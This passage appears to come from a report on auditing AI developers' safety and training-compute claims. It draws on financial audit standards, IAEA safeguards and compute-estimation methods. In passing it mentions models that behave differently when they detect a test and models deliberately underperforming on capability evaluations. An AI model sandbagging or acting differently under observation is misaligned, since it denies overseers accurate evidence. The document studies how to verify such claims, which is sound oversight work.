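The company's filing is then substantially deficient and counts as late. That can stop the company from using the short form for selling new securities or the form for issuing shares to employees. It also affects a rule that investors rely on to resell certain shares. Adverse opinions and disclaimers have the same result. The staff may accept a qualified report in rare cases, but the company must ask before filing. The manual is staff guidance that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved, but a company that needs to raise money can't easily ignore it.

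In *Accounting Series Release No. 115* (1970), the SEC questioned whether some auditors had qualified their opinions on matters so significant that their reports no longer met SEC rules.

The PCAOB's standard allows a scope qualification, but a listed company can hardly ever use one. This gives the company more reason to grant its auditor access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that showing an auditor a secret file would cost a company $10 million. If a qualified opinion would cost it $2 million in higher interest on its loans, it keeps the file closed and accepts the qualification. If a qualified opinion instead means a missed filing that costs $50 million, it opens the file. The auditor doesn't have to threaten the company, because both sides know what will happen if she can't finish the audit.

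Because the auditor's refusal to give an opinion makes secrecy more expensive, readers can also infer more from the gaps that remain. A company that is only protecting a $10 million secret now opens the file, while one hiding a $100 million fraud still doesn't.

This also puts pressure on the auditor. If she misses a stock count, the SEC's staff expect her to satisfy herself by other procedures, and she must not then hint at a reservation in her report. Readers lose nothing if those procedures are adequate. But if they are weak, the company has a strong incentive to persuade her that they are good enough, and readers of the published report won't learn of the gap. A rule that makes reservations very damaging to a company will lead auditors to express fewer of them, including some that readers need.

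How much pressure a disclaimer puts on a company also depends on whether the regulator pays attention to it. Deloitte disclaimed an opinion on the internal controls of Cray, a supercomputer maker, when it could not complete its work on them. Experts told Compliance Week that disclaimers on internal controls might affect market analysts but would probably get little attention from the SEC at the time.

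An AI regulator could copy the SEC's refusal to accept scope qualifications, but it would have to distinguish between their causes. The SEC can treat them all alike because companies can nearly always arrange for someone to count their inventory. No one can currently verify some claims about AI, so a blanket refusal would punish developers for the state of the science. They would probably respond by making fewer claims. A better rule would reject reports in which the developer withheld evidence and accept those in which the auditor could show that the evidence didn't exist. The regulator would also need to specify which records developers must keep, so that they couldn't withhold records and claim to have lost them.

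### Emphasis paragraphs and key audit matters

Because a qualified opinion is so damaging to a company, managers may ask the auditor to put the problem in a milder part of the report, such as an emphasis-of-matter paragraph. There, she points readers to something the company has already disclosed that they need to know to understand the accounts. *Auditor Reporting COVID 19 Considerations* (2020), from the Center for Audit Quality, an American body for the auditing profession, gives an example. A company discloses serious doubt about whether it will survive the pandemic. Its auditor accepts that the managers' plans reduce the danger, but draws attention to the disclosure because she considers it so important.

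In that example, the auditor has the evidence she needs and agrees with what the company wrote. Under ISAE 3000 (Revised), an emphasis paragraph may refer only to information in the company's own statement, and it must make clear that the auditor's conclusion is not modified. An AI auditor who never saw the test logs can't meet the second condition, because she has no basis for an unmodified conclusion, even if the developer openly admits that it withheld the logs. An "other matter" paragraph covers matters outside the company's statement, but it must also make clear that her conclusion is not modified.

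ISAE 3000 (Revised) makes an exception when a developer has broken its policy but described the breach properly, for example by writing, "We ran every test in our policy except two, which we skipped." If the contract requires the auditor to judge the developer's statement and not its conduct, the standard requires her to give an unqualified conclusion with an emphasis paragraph about the skipped tests. A reader who looks only at the conclusion would miss the breach. The exception covers errors that a company has described, so it doesn't apply when evidence is missing.

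Key audit matters are the issues that mattered most during an audit, such as a difficult estimate. The auditor explains them but gives no separate opinion on them. If a missing log leads her to modify her opinion, ISA 705 requires her to describe it in the section that explains the basis for that opinion, even though managers might prefer to see it listed among the key audit matters as one of several technical difficulties. If she disclaims an opinion, she normally can't include key audit matters at all, because discussing her work on other areas could make those areas look more credible than they are.

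### Safety claims have no total

The rules for accounts work partly because every item is in the same currency and feeds into totals such as profit or net assets. An auditor can therefore compare what she couldn't check with the whole. A developer's safety claims have no common unit, so she can't add "we ran the tests" to "we monitored our staff", or treat one unverified claim out of five as 20% of the total.

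Accountants consider more than size, however. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider how much an item matters to a particular company, as inventory does to a manufacturer, and what a reasonable person relying on the accounts would need. An auditor of an AI developer can also ask what a reader would decide differently if the unverified claim were false. But she can't borrow a ready-made threshold from accounting. When the SEC's staff published their best-known guidance on materiality in the Federal Register (1999), they warned that it was not definitive outside financial statements, where other factors may apply.

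ISA 705's three criteria for "pervasive" don't work equally well for AI developers' claims. The first, whether the effects spread beyond one item, works well, because the auditor can list which claims depend on the one she couldn't verify. For example, if a developer may have trained its model on the test questions, the model's high scores on them mean little, even if the auditor watched the developer run the test. The second, whether a substantial proportion of the report is affected, works only for claims that contain a number, such as training compute. The third, whether readers need the information to understand the whole, applies in ISA 705 only to written explanations, which make up almost all of a safety report.

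Cases in which several uncertainties interact, which the IAASB calls extremely rare, could be common in AI. The same internal logs may support claims about testing, monitoring and incidents, and a model that behaves differently when it detects a test could cast doubt on several results at once.

An overall opinion also needs an overall claim. Company accounts are a single document that managers prepare under agreed rules, but a developer may publish five unconnected claims. An auditor cannot then judge whether a problem is pervasive, because the claims do not form a whole. The parties can fix this by agreeing on a broader claim, such as that the developer followed its own safety policy. According to the Journal of Accountancy, US accountants can also carry out a direct examination, in which the company itself does not have to measure or evaluate the subject. An auditor could then judge a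 developer's conduct against its policy even if the developer refused to claim that it had complied.

Some claims can't be verified by anyone yet. Financial auditors face a similar problem when accounts depend on a future event, such as the outcome of a lawsuit. Under AS 3105, the absence of information about the outcome is not in itself a scope limitation. Managers estimate the outcome, and the auditor assesses whether the evidence that is or should be available supports their estimate. The scope is limited only if she can't get enough evidence to support the managers' position, for instance because they withheld or deleted it.

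By analogy, an auditor who can't confirm that a model is unable to help build a weapon could examine whether the developer had good grounds for thinking so. This is better than treating every scientific uncertainty as a gap in the audit. But accountants can usually compare a company's estimates with its past experience, whereas a developer has little experience with a model more capable than any before it. Readers could also mistake "the developer's judgement was reasonable" for "the model is safe", so an auditor who uses this approach should state the narrower meaning in the opinion itself.

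This leaves much to judgement, and a developer could look for an auditor whose judgement suits it. The auditor and the developer could reduce the problem by agreeing, before the work starts, on a list of claims so central that failure to verify any one of them would mean a disclaimer. The developer could use the list to work out which evidence it can withhold with little effect on the opinion, but it probably has a good idea of that already. If the list is public, readers can see whether the auditor stuck to it.

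### One audit of five claims

Suppose an insurer is deciding whether to cover a developer against losses caused by its new model. The developer states that it followed its own safety policy when it released the model, and supports this with five claims:

1. It ran every dangerous-capability test in the policy on the released version.
2. It kept the test questions out of the training data.
3. It used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, the level at which the policy requires a review by outside experts.
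4. Before release, staff used the model only through a system that monitored it.
5. It reported every serious incident to its board.

The policy supplies the criteria, and the auditor is to give reasonable assurance on the overall statement.

First, suppose she can verify everything except the compute figure. She has confirmed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but a fire destroyed the records of a second group of chips. She calculates that those chips could have added at most 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on how many there were and how many days they were available. The total might be as high as 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over the limit. The gap is material because the developer may have skipped a review that its policy required. It is not pervasive, because a higher total would not cast doubt on the tests, the data, the monitoring or the incident reports.

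She therefore qualifies her opinion. She could write that, except for the possible effects of the matter she describes, the developer followed its policy in all material respects. She would explain the fire and give both figures. The insurer could then ask for the outside review before agreeing to cover the developer. If the second group of chips had been half the size, the total could not have exceeded 7.5 × 10²⁵, and she would have had enough evidence for the claim and no reason to modify her opinion.

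Now suppose that the compute figure is fine, but she can't verify that the developer ran the tests on the released version. This is still only one claim in five, but the policy exists mainly to stop the developer from releasing a dangerous model, and the developer relies on the tests to find out whether a model is dangerous. If she can't verify that they were run on the released version, the insurer can learn little from the other four claims about whether the release was justified. The case resembles that of the investment worth over 90% of a company's net assets, so she should disclaim an opinion.

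Next, suppose she can't verify three claims, the ones about training data, monitoring and incidents. The evidence for all three is in one internal logging system, and managers won't let her see it. She asks them to reconsider, goes to the board, and interviews staff to look for other evidence. If none of this works, she has to judge how much the possible errors could affect. If test questions leaked into the training data, the test results in the first claim would be misleading. Unmonitored use could have caused incidents that nobody recorded. The problem affects almost everything the insurer wants to know, so it is pervasive, and a signed statement from managers can't replace the missing evidence.

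Under ISA 705, the auditor would resign if she could, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. If she disclaimed, her report could not also give a clean opinion on the tests or the compute figure, although she verified both. She would have to explain why she had no access to the logs, and that explanation may be the most useful part of the report for the insurer.

Three gaps don't always lead to a disclaimer. Suppose instead that she can see the logging system, but a power cut wiped out one day of monitoring records, and one small dataset and the minutes of one board meeting are missing. Each gap could hide something material, but the possible effects are confined and the causes are unrelated. After considering the gaps together, she could reasonably give a qualified opinion with three exceptions.

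Finally, suppose managers relent and give her access to the logging system. She finds that the test questions were in the training data and that several teams had used the model for weeks without monitoring. She now has evidence of errors that undermine the whole statement, so she must give an adverse opinion. The developer might prefer a disclaimer, but she can't issue one because she no longer lacks evidence on these matters.

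## Reports that do not rest on a single overall opinion

Each of the accountants' four opinions is a single verdict on everything the auditor examined, so a disclaimer can obscure what she confirmed. Several other kinds of report avoid this problem, but each can obscure, in a different way, what the auditor could not verify.

Suppose a developer's policy lists 20 dangerous-capability tests, and the developer claims that it ran all of them on the released version of a model before releasing it. The auditor sees complete logs for 17 of them. A contractor ran the other three, which concern biological weapons, and the developer won't show her the contractor's logs because of a confidentiality agreement. She has the contractor's invoice for the right week and a signed letter from the developer, but neither proves which version the contractor tested.

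### Separate verdicts for each claim

The auditor could give each claim its own verdict, such as "confirmed", "contradicted" or "could not be assessed". "Could not be assessed" should mean that she tried to check the claim and failed. If she also uses it for claims she never looked at, readers can't tell whether the developer refused access or the claim was outside her contract. She should also give the reason next to the verdict.

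An auditor who gives a separate verdict on each claim doesn't break the ban on piecemeal opinions, because she gives no opinion on the whole. But the developer can advertise the claims she confirmed and leave out the rest. The contract could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to publish all the verdicts or none.

A list of verdicts can also hide how the claims depend on each other. Suppose the auditor confirms that a model scored badly on a test of hacking skills, but can't assess whether it was deliberately underperforming. If she lists these findings separately, a hurried reader will take the low score as evidence that the model is bad at hacking. She should say in the first verdict that the score reflects the model's ability only if the model was trying.

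Developers can improve the tally by adding easy claims. One failure in 25 looks better than one in five, even if the 20 extra claims are about whether staff completed training. The auditor should therefore settle the list of claims before starting and avoid printing a total. Separate verdicts work best when the claims are fairly independent and different readers care about different ones.

### Findings without a conclusion

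Under ISRS 4400, the international standard for agreed-upon procedures engagements, the client and the accountant agree on a list of steps. The accountant carries them out and reports what she found, without giving a conclusion. For example, a bank might want to know whether 50 of a shopkeeper's invoices match the shop's stock list. The accountant would report that 48 matched, and the bank would decide whether the other two matter.

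Reporting specific findings without an overall opinion suits claims that nobody knows how to verify. An auditor can't confirm that a model is unable to help build a weapon, but she can report how it responded to 500 specified requests. This gives readers a fact they can use without overstating what she knows.

These reports can hide missing evidence, depending on which steps are agreed. Suppose a developer provides logs for only 17 of 20 tests. If the agreed step is to check that the logs provided name the released version, the auditor will report that all 17 do. If the step is to request logs for all 20 tests, she will report that three are missing. Both reports are accurate, but the first could lead readers to think nothing was missing.

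As with a narrowed claim, readers have to compare the steps with the developer's original wording to notice how they differ. The format is therefore safest for readers who helped choose the steps, as an insurer or regulator might. It's a poor way to inform the public, who may assume that "no exceptions found" means the claim is true.

### Limited assurance

How much a reader learns from a limited-assurance conclusion, that nothing wrong came to the auditor's attention, depends on how hard she looked.

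Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and that no audit wrongly rejects a true claim. A thorough audit catches 90 of the false claims, so 10 of the 910 claims that pass are false, or about 1%. A light audit catches only 30, so 70 of the 970 that pass are false, or about 7%. The light audit lowers the chance that a claim is false only from 10% to 7%, so a reader who mistakes it for a thorough one will be far too confident in the claims that pass.

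An auditor using this wording also can't ignore evidence that she needed and couldn't get. In the example, the developer refused to let her see three logs, so something did come to her attention, and she would have to modify a limited-assurance conclusion too.

Limited assurance is suitable when the evidence is available but a full audit would cost more than its result is worth, as with a quarterly check between annual audits. The conclusion is much more useful if the auditor states how long the work took and what access she had.

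### Excluding a supplier openly

Companies that store or process other companies' data often commission a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines how they protect it. Many of them rent computers from a larger supplier, whose security the accountant may have no right to inspect. Under the carve-out method, the report describes the supplier's services and explicitly excludes its controls. The accountant can then give a clean opinion on everything else.

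The parties agree on a carve-out in advance, unlike a scope limitation. Readers learn from it where the audit stopped and whom to ask next, but nothing about the supplier. The supplier's own auditor may also have carved out the same work, assuming that the customer was responsible for it.

An AI developer might rent its data centre, build on another company's model or pay a contractor to run tests. Excluding a contractor's work from the audit, known as a carve-out, is reasonable if someone else audits the contractor and readers can get that report. It's much less reasonable if the excluded work is central to the claim. If a developer could carve out any contractor, it would have a reason to give contractors its riskiest work.

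The auditor also shouldn't use a carve-out to hide a refusal that she encounters partway through the audit. Readers need to know that she asked for evidence and did not receive it.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose telling readers how deep the whole audit went. Each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) leaves the auditor taking something on trust:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | When it might be ready |
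|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, with queries to the model and some internal documents | Most of what the company tells her, including how it trained the model | Ready in January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least, with samples of logs and training data, and interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving her | Early to mid-2026 |
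| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to the models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and the dates they give for both are based on significant investment beginning soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They roughly estimate that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and the higher levels cost several million dollars a year.

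The levels are useful because they tell readers which problems the auditor could not have found. At AAL-1 she can't detect intentional concealment or a training run that the company never mentioned. At AAL-2 she can catch a company that reports only its favourable test results, but she would probably miss a sophisticated fraud.

However, a level describes the whole audit, and the evidence can vary a lot from claim to claim. An auditor at AAL-2 might rerun a sample of the company's tests and still have to accept its compute figure on trust, as Brundage and colleagues expect at the lower levels. A reader who sees only "AAL-2" can't tell which claims the auditor checked. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "limited assurance" but acknowledge that such work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields, so the name may also mislead accountants.

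The levels also don't specify what an auditor should write when a company refuses access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when the company lacks adequate justification for refusing, and cite ISA 705 and AS 3105 as precedents. Under both standards, a refusal can prevent a company from getting a clean opinion, but the auditor doesn't go as far as concluding that the company's claim is false.

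### Declared and undeclared material

Nuclear inspectors have long faced the problem that a country may have nuclear material it hasn't declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries keep nuclear material out of weapons, deals with this by drawing two conclusions. The narrower one is that the material a country declared stayed in peaceful use. The broader one is that all of its nuclear material did, which requires the agency to also find "no indications of undeclared nuclear material and activities", in the words of an IAEA report on Iran (2025).

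The broader conclusion requires more access, which countries grant by signing an additional protocol. The protocol gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places. In 2024, 137 countries had both this protocol and a full safeguards agreement. The IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 of them and only the narrower one for 61.

A country in the lower group hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency was still evaluating 63 countries with the protocol when it reported on 2025. It drew no conclusion at all for some countries with an outdated agreement meant for those with little nuclear material. The IAEA explains that this agreement suspends the country's duty to provide a full initial report and the agency's right to verify.

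The agency's treatment of Ukraine and Iran shows why the cause of a verification gap matters. It could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine because, according to the European Union, conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some material. It still drew the narrower conclusion and found no sign of anything worrying.

The IAEA could not draw a conclusion about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities, and the European Union blamed Iran's persistent lack of cooperation. In January, the IAEA (2026) had warned Iran that it would be unable to reach a conclusion without declarations and access. Iran replied that attacks on the country and the threat of more made normal inspections legally untenable.

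Later in the year the agency reported that it could not rule out diversion of declared material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran had declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the agency did not know its exact location or whether it held any nuclear material. So the agency needs more than a declaration to reach even the narrower conclusion that declared material has not been diverted.

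An AI auditor could use the same two conclusions. The narrower one might be that the training runs a developer declared happened as described, and the broader one might be that she also found no sign of undeclared runs. In an ordinary audit, readers may have to trust that the auditor asked the managers whether they had shown her everything. With this format, readers can learn from her conclusion whether she was able to check. This makes it especially suitable for claims about totals, or about things a developer says it didn't do.

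But a finding of "no indications" has the same weakness as limited assurance, because its value depends on how thoroughly the inspectors looked. The format also doesn't help much with the three missing test logs, since the developer declared those tests and the auditor still can't check them.

### Disclosing access and limits

Another approach is to standardise what auditors tell readers about their working conditions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template that covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The auditors also explain their choices, assumptions and limitations, and can say what would make the findings out of date, such as further training of the model.

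Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by both developers and outside evaluators, on how fully they covered each item. Scores ran from 0 (absent) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.30 for limitations, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. The scores measure what a report discloses, so an excellent evaluation could still score badly.

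The low score for access comes partly from reports by outside evaluators, not only from developers, who don't need anyone's permission to test their own models. Of the seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government AI safety institutes, four gave no information about access or resources, and none explained how the evaluators were chosen or paid. Readers of those four could not have known whether the evaluators lacked evidence they needed.

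A disclosure can also leave out who ran the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which Kenya's AI safety institute designed tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Similarly, an auditor who writes good questions but receives the answers from the developer can judge those answers but can't be sure which model produced them.

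The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluators, also sets minimum conditions in its standard, AEF-1. These cover access, resources, freedom to choose methods and present results, and openness about those methods. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, evaluators should at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally examine its internals. A reader can then see what access the auditor had and whether that access met an agreed minimum.

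But a report could meet every condition and still not say whether the developer's claim is true. The auditor gives readers a list of conditions and leaves them to work out how those conditions affect each claim. Many readers won't know, for instance, that four days of testing is too short. Disclosure is therefore more useful as an addition to the other formats than as a replacement.

### One claim in four formats

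The auditor in the example could write up the 20 tests in any of these ways:

| Format | What she writes | What the reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts | "Confirmed for 17 tests. Could not be assessed for three biological tests, because the developer withheld the logs." | Whether the release was justified without the three tests |
| Agreed-upon procedures | "We requested 20 logs and received 17, all naming the released version. The developer declined to provide three." | Whether the auditor thinks the logs are genuine or the gap is serious |
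| Limited assurance | "Except for the possible effects of three biological tests whose logs the developer withheld, nothing came to our attention to suggest that the claim is wrong." | How likely she was to find a problem with the other 17 |
| Carve-out | "In our opinion, the developer ran 17 of the tests as claimed. A contractor was responsible for the other three, which we did not examine." | Whether the developer would have refused to show the logs |

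An insurer worried about biological weapons learns most from the separate verdicts. In them, the auditor identifies the tests that matter to the insurer, explains why she couldn't check them, and reports that she could check the rest. The agreed-upon procedures give the insurer almost the same facts, but only because someone thought to request all 20 logs.

The carve-out leaves out the refusal because the auditor agreed not to ask. This can be a serious omission, since a refusal may be evidence that the claim is false. But the carve-out does tell the insurer that a contractor has the evidence. The other three don't mention this, though the auditor could easily add it to any of them.

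All four are more informative than an overall disclaimer with no explanation. But a busy reader might stop at "confirmed for 17 tests" or "in our opinion" and miss that the auditor could not verify everything, which is hard to miss after reading "we do not express an opinion".

### One verdict or many

The main argument for a single verdict is that people can act on it. A lender can require the borrower to get an unmodified opinion, and a regulator can reject any report without one, as the SEC does. It would be much harder to write a rule for a page of 30 verdicts, because someone would have to decide which failures matter, and the developer would argue that its own don't. A single verdict is also harder to hide, since a disclaimer of opinion has no favourable part for a company to quote.

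A single overall opinion also requires a qualified person to combine the evidence. Suppose an auditor confirms five claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. If any errors are independent, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. If a single cause, such as a forged set of logs, would make all five false, the chance is close to 95%. The auditor may know which case is closer to the truth, but a reader who sees only five separate confirmations probably doesn't.

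Brundage and colleagues warn of a related mistake they call an abstraction error, in which someone judges a whole system or company from one component. Auditors who report only on separate claims make this error easier to make, because each verdict may be right even though none covers the most dangerous activity.

The case for many verdicts is that readers want to know different things. A hospital choosing a model for its records may care only about data security, and a disclaimer issued because of the biological tests wouldn't help it. The industry also favours specific claims. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessments as a way to confirm particular evaluations or claims about capabilities and safeguards.

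Separate verdicts may also make auditors more honest. Writing "could not be assessed" beside one claim harms the client less than a disclaimer would, so an auditor may be more willing to do it. But for the same reason, the client will feel less pressure to hand over the evidence.

The disagreement depends partly on whether anyone can combine the evidence well enough to justify a single verdict. Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to examine whole companies, say that researchers still need to develop a standard way to combine different kinds of evidence into a picture of a company's risk. Until one exists, two careful auditors could see the same evidence about a developer and reach different overall verdicts, though they would probably agree on most of the individual claims.

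For now, an auditor could give separate verdicts and add one overall answer to a narrow question, such as whether she confirmed everything on an agreed list of central claims, like the list suggested earlier for disclaimers. In the example, the answer would be no. A lender or regulator could base a rule on that answer, and the hospital could still read the verdict on data security. The developer would try to keep the list short, so its insurer or regulator should help decide what goes on it.

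Whoever hires the auditor usually has the most influence over the format. A developer that expects trouble over the contractor's logs would do best to propose a carve-out, which would give it a clean opinion and no record of a refusal. An insurer that prefers separate verdicts has to ask for them before the developer and the auditor sign their contract.

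## Reporting on training compute

Training compute is a single number that readers can compare with a legal threshold, but it is harder to audit than it looks. The auditor has to estimate the number, and she may not know about every computer that contributed to it.

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers. California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers that exceed it and have annual revenue of more than $500 million must disclose how they govern their AI, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

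In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that compute was the most suitable measure for identifying models that need scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks. In a study of the same title for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) report that this correlation has weakened as developers find other ways to improve models. They still recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

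### What counts towards the total

The thresholds are precise, but a model's total depends on what the developer includes. The European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines published in July 2025:

| Counts | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| All training that changes the model's parameters, including fine-tuning | Tests of the finished model |
| Generating synthetic training data that isn't public, including examples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is public |
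| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate |
| | Experiments that only teach the staff something |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

Synthetic data, which a model generates for use in training, can change the total a lot. If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best 10, the total under the Commission's definition includes the compute used to generate all 100. Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving this compute out. An auditor who used their definition could therefore reach a lower total than one who used the Commission's, from the same evidence and without making a mistake.

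California's compute threshold covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model can cross the threshold after release, so the auditor should state the cutoff date for her count.

The Commission lets developers estimate training compute by any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and requires them to document their assumptions and uncertainties. If a developer reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true figure could be between 5.6 and 10.4 × 10²⁴ and still be within the margin, so the model could be over the EU threshold of 10²⁵. An auditor who has confirmed only that the estimate follows the guidelines should state that they have not confirmed that the model is below the threshold.

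### Two ways to estimate compute

The first method uses the size of the model and of its training data. A dense model uses all its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for every token. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working backwards to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds 4. So:

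training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The formula omits some of the computation that relates tokens to each other, but this usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the auditor should count only those.

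The second method uses the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that they achieve in practice. It is typically between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or earlier calculations.

Suppose a developer ran 40,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and each chip had a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At full speed, the chips would have performed 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The total would be about 0.9 × 10²⁶ at 30% utilisation, 1.2 × 10²⁶ at 40%, and 1.6 × 10²⁶ at 50%. It reaches California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations at about 32% utilisation, so an auditor who knows only the number of chips and how long they ran can't tell which side of the threshold the model is on.

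Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both estimates. The two usually agree to within a factor of two, and they suggest treating more than a tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold would help detect a grossly false figure, but not a report of 0.9 × 10²⁶ when the true figure was 1.3 × 10²⁶.

The study also suggests combining the two estimates into one figure with the harmonic mean, an average that leans towards the smaller number. If the estimates were 0.6 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁶, the harmonic mean would be 0.8 × 10²⁶. An auditor who reported only that figure would hide that one estimate was above the threshold, so she should report both estimates.

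Close agreement between the two estimates does not always show that either is correct. The usual measure of utilisation compares the tokens processed per second with the most the chips could process. If the developer calculates utilisation this way, the second formula reduces to the first, and the two estimates will match even if the developer has understated the number of tokens. The auditor needs at least one input from another source, such as the chips' own activity records.

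### When a range is enough

Suppose the developer with 40,000 chips claims that its total was below 10²⁶, and the auditor obtains detailed logs. Utilisation in the logs was between 31% and 34%, so the total was between 0.96 and 1.06 × 10²⁶. The auditor has seen everything she asked for but still can't say whether the model is over the threshold. Both methods give only approximations, partly because the software that runs the chips affects the exact number of operations.

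The uncertainty about total training compute is estimation uncertainty, which a range describes well. The auditor could give an unmodified opinion on a claim that the total was between 0.96 and 1.06 × 10²⁶, but not on the developer's claim that it was below 10²⁶. The developer could restate its claim as a range or accept the duties that apply above that threshold.

Suppose the developer has the utilisation logs but won't share them. The auditor could assume utilisation of 30% to 50% and report a range of 0.9 to 1.6 × 10²⁶. Her arithmetic would be right, but readers would think that nobody could measure the total more precisely, when the developer has the records to do so. She should therefore say what evidence would have narrowed the range and why she didn't have it.

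### A site the auditor can't inspect

A range is even less suitable when the auditor doesn't know whether a group of chips worked on the model at all. Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and claims to be below California's threshold of 10²⁶. The auditor has checked the declared site thoroughly, so we can treat its figure as exact. But the developer also has a second site with 10,000 of the same chips and won't let the auditor inspect it. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, that site could have added 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. Any utilisation above about 26% over those 90 days would have put the total over the threshold.

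If the developer didn't use the second site for this model, the total is 8 × 10²⁵. If it used the whole site throughout, the total is probably well over 10²⁶. The auditor has no evidence about which is more likely, and the developer chose what to run there and has a reason to keep its declared total low. If she reported a total of "between 8 and 11 × 10²⁵", readers would probably assume that the truth was somewhere in the middle. The upper figure also covers only the site she knows about.

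The calculation still helps show whether the gap is material. A second site with only 2,500 chips could have added at most 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even at peak speed, so she could have confirmed the claim without visiting it. She would have had to check that 10¹⁵ was the chips' peak in every number format, since a less precise format can double their speed. With 10,000 chips, the gap is material for California. It can't change the model's classification in the EU, where 8 × 10²⁵ is already far over the threshold, although a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would be outside the Commission's 30% margin.

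The right opinion depends on what else the audit covers. If compute is one of several claims, as in the earlier audit of five, the auditor should qualify her opinion. If the only claim is that the total was below 10²⁶, the possible error affects everything she has to judge, so she should disclaim. A qualified opinion would amount to saying that the total was below the threshold unless it was above it. She could write:

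> We do not express an opinion on whether the developer used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train the model. The developer declared 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, all at its first site. It also controls a second site with 10,000 chips. It refused to let us inspect that site or its job logs, citing a contract with another customer, and its board upheld the refusal. Electricity bills show that the second site was operating during the 90 days of training, but not which jobs it ran. If all its chips had worked on this model at 40% utilisation, they would have added 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. We could not obtain enough evidence to rule this out.

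The auditor confirmed the figure of 8 × 10²⁵, but she reports it as the developer's because of the ban on piecemeal opinions. If readers need to know that she confirmed it, the parties can agree from the start on separate claims about declared and undeclared training, just as the nuclear inspectors draw two separate conclusions.

### Accounting for the second site's chips

The developer might be able to settle the matter without opening the site by proving that the chips were used for other work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this compute accounting. The operator of a data centre adds up the work it can prove, compares the total with the most its chips could have done, and shows that too little capacity is left for a violation. In the example, if utilisation was 40%, the developer would need to account for about 36% of the site's chip-hours.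 The paper rates the method's feasibility as medium and its development time as less than a year.

Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In the paper's example, a developer declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The Commission doesn't count the repeats, so the 50% excess may be legitimate, but a developer could also use this explanation to hide extra training.

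If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider already has much of the relevant data for billing. Erben and colleagues note that this data can provide an upper bound on the size of a customer's training run. But a developer can get around this by splitting the run between providers.

### What new technical methods could add

More ambitious proposals try to make chips and training software produce evidence that the developer can't easily fake. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early design with three parts:

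1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's parameters in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors check that training from this record would produce the snapshots.
3. Governments track the supply of chips, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If one chip in ten had been used in an undeclared run, a sample of 44 would include at least one such chip about 99% of the time. But inspectors can sample only from chips they know about, so the design needs an inventory. Shavit acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might lack the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology for the full system was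 not yet available.

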